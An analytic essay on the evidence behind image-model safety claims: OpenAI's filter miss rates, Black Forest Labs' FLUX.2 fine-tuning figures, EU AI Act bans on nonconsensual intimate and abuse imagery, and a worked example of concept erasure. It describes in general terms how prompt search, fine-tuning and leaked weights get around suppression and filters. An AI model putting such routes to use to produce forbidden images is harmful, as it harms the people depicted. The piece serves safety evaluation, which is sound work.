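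Some of the low rates come from small samples. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single image and the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. Those for extremism are consistent with 39 prompts, and with zero failures in 39, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.4%. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample sizes limit precision and that its automatic labels may be wrong. It also warns that the prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so the rates don't show how often real users see such images.

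New features require new tests. OpenAI added animated pictures in Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026. Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report in Arabic, explains that the movement or order of the frames can create a forbidden scene even if each frame looks harmless. OpenAI added special controls for this but conceded that such violations remain hard to detect. On 3,077 hard image prompts, the service failed to block forbidden output 1.72% of the time with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare. According to OpenAI, the overall differences from version 2.5 were not statistically significant.

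A large service also has to keep checking its images after launch. Arab 48 cites OpenAI's figure of more than 4 billion images a week. If one in a million showed forbidden content, the service would produce more than 4,000 such images a week, and a test of a few thousand prompts could not detect a rate that low.

For child sexual abuse imagery, OpenAI checks uploads against digital fingerprints of known images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find new ones, as it explains in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. Outsiders have trouble judging how well such classifiers work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses. OpenAI has now published a model card for a classifier of its own on its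 *Deployment safety* page.

Filters work better when the model behind them already suppresses the content. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two hosted models on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 40% of the time. Nano Banana Pro tends to alter a prompt to make the image milder. Seedream relies on blocking, and when a prompt gets past its filters, the image is often extremely harmful. An edit that only suppresses a concept can therefore be worth making, because it limits the damage when a filter fails.

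The developer should measure the output filter's miss rate on the edited model's own images, because the model's failures and the filter's may be related. Suppose the edited model produces nudity from 5% of hard prompts and the filter misses 4% of nude images. If the two failures are independent, users see nudity on 0.2% of hard prompts. But the nude images the edited model still produces may be unusual ones that the filter tends to miss, and in the worst case all 5% get through.

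If someone steals or leaks a hosted model's weights, others can run the model without its filters, even though nobody tested it as an open-weight model.

### What Black Forest Labs reports about its open models

Black Forest Labs can't depend on filters to the same extent, so its claims about the weights matter more. According to the model card for *FLUX.2-dev*, a 32-billion-parameter model, the company filtered nudity, pornography and known abuse material from the training data. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to prevent it from producing abuse imagery or nonconsensual sexual images of real people, whether from text or uploaded pictures. An outside evaluator tested the final version with about 2,800 prompts. The card states that the model resisted better than leading open-weight rivals, but gives no rates.

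The company describes its fine-tuning as "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". This is a more careful claim than the claims of permanent removal in some erasure papers.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives more figures, covering five FLUX.2 models. Cinder, an outside firm, tested early, intermediate and final versions, along with other companies' open-weight models. It used about 3,800 prompts, with and without uploaded pictures, and people labelled the results. Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.

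These figures are stronger evidence than most erasure papers offer for harmful content, because they cover image inputs and use human labels. But they are all relative. If an early version failed on half the prompts, a 77% reduction would leave a failure rate of 11.5%, and a 98% reduction would leave 1%. The company's chart compares each model with the worst one tested, so readers can't work out the actual rates. Some models accepted only one kind of input and were tested only with that kind of attack, so the comparison between companies is less even.

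Cinder's findings also guided the fine-tuning. If the final test used prompts similar to those in the earlier rounds, the improvement may be smaller on untried prompts.

The main gap, which Black Forest Labs acknowledges, is that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to undo than those of other models, but no test supports this. Fine-tuning is routine for these models. The Hugging Face page for FLUX.2-dev lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions, most of them presumably harmless. Given the resurgence seen in Stable Diffusion, the company's models need the same test.

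The FLUX.2-dev licence adds some protection by requiring users to apply filters or review images by hand. Black Forest Labs may contact known users at random to check. This gives the company some influence over businesses that want to follow the rules, but little over someone who runs the model privately. Two smaller FLUX.2 models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters. The card for one of them, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence.

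The table sets the two developers' main claims beside the figures they published.

| Developer | Claim | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filtered training data | None |
| OpenAI | The complete service rarely shows unsafe images | 1.09% and 1.41% of hard prompts |
| Black Forest Labs | Filtered training data | None |
| Black Forest Labs | Fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities | 77% to 98%, without the starting rates |
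| Black Forest Labs | Fewer vulnerabilities than rival open models | More than 10 times fewer |
| Black Forest Labs | Standard moderation nearly eliminates the rest | None |
| Black Forest Labs | Safeguards are harder to undo by retraining | Not measured |

Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to estimate how much harm its release adds, since a determined user will choose the least protected model available. But it is a poor safety standard by itself, because a developer can meet it just by having careless rivals, and the result goes out of date when a rival improves.

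Black Forest Labs also points out that nobody can withdraw every copy of a released model once someone finds a weakness. OpenAI, by contrast, can retrain a filter after a failure. An open-weight model therefore needs stronger evidence at the time of release.

### What the law tests

The EU has added two bans to Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. As the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains, one forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities,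 without their consent. The other concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Both bans define the prohibited systems by what they generate, not by whether a model's weights retain a concept. A developer can therefore stay outside the bans without proving that the concept was removed, but claiming removal is no defence if the system still produces the images.

The bans cover systems designed to produce such images, such as "nudifier" apps, and some other systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* adds that they work differently for providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use one. A company with a general-purpose image model therefore can't assume it is exempt because it intended the model for other uses. Its safeguards will presumably matter, and it should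 check the regulation for the exact conditions that apply to providers.

The ban on intimate images calls for a different test from the one in most erasure papers. A model that draws nude imaginary adults would do badly on I2P without producing anything the ban covers, while one that does well might still undress a real person in an uploaded photograph. No model can determine from a photograph whether the person consented. The relevant test therefore runs on the complete system, using pictures of identifiable adults who have agreed to take part.

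The AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system. A hosted service's filters are also part of the system, so good filters should count in the provider's favour. With open weights, one company may train the model and another may build a product from it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a missing safeguard.

A tester who shows that a model can produce abuse imagery may commit a crime in doing so. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the EU ban allows for a "without right" defence under national law. A tester's legal position may therefore depend on the country. In November 2025, the UK government proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such imagery.

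The UK proposal concerns the capability itself, unlike the EU bans. But it only permitted testing and set no standard that a model had to meet. A developer should confirm that such a permission is in force and covers its staff or contractors before anyone relies on it.

### One edited model, two releases

Suppose a company has edited a diffusion model to stop it from producing nudity, and is considering both a hosted service that accepts only text prompts and an open-weight release. These are its test results, with figures invented for illustration.

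| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, written prompts | 60% of images show nudity |
| Edited model, same prompts | 3% |
| Edited model, black-box prompt search | 20% |
| Edited model after training on harmless portraits, written prompts | 45% |
| Output filter, on nude images from the edited model | Misses 2% |

On the hosted service, nudity would get through on about 0.06% of the written prompts (3% × 2%) and 0.4% of attempts in a prompt search (20% × 2%), if the filter does equally well on both. The company should check these estimates by running both tests on the complete service.

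At a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, a user who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If the service notices the pattern and suspends the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. Such monitoring therefore reduces the risk as much as a much better edit would.

With that monitoring in place, the text-only service is a reasonable release. The likely failure is that a determined user gets a nude picture of an imaginary adult. Users can't train the model, so they can't cause resurgence, but the company must repeat the tests whenever it updates the model. The company should leave image uploads switched off for now, because none of its tests covers them and a failure there could harm a real person who never used the service.

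The filter and the account limits don't apply to the open-weight release. Anyone can run the prompt search, which has a 20% success rate, as often as they like. Training on harmless portraits raises the rate at which ordinary prompts produce the concept to 45%, three-quarters of the base model's rate, so users could accidentally undo most of the edit. The company can't claim that this model resists recovery of the concept, and testing its activations would not change that.

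Whether the company should publish the weights anyway depends largely on whether the base model is already public. If it is, the edited version gives a determined user almost nothing new and spares ordinary users some unwanted nudity. The company could publish it with a claim limited to the written prompts it tested. If the base model is private, publishing the edited weights would release most of its ability to produce nudity, and the company could never take them back. In that case, the company should keep the weights private and offer only the hosted service.
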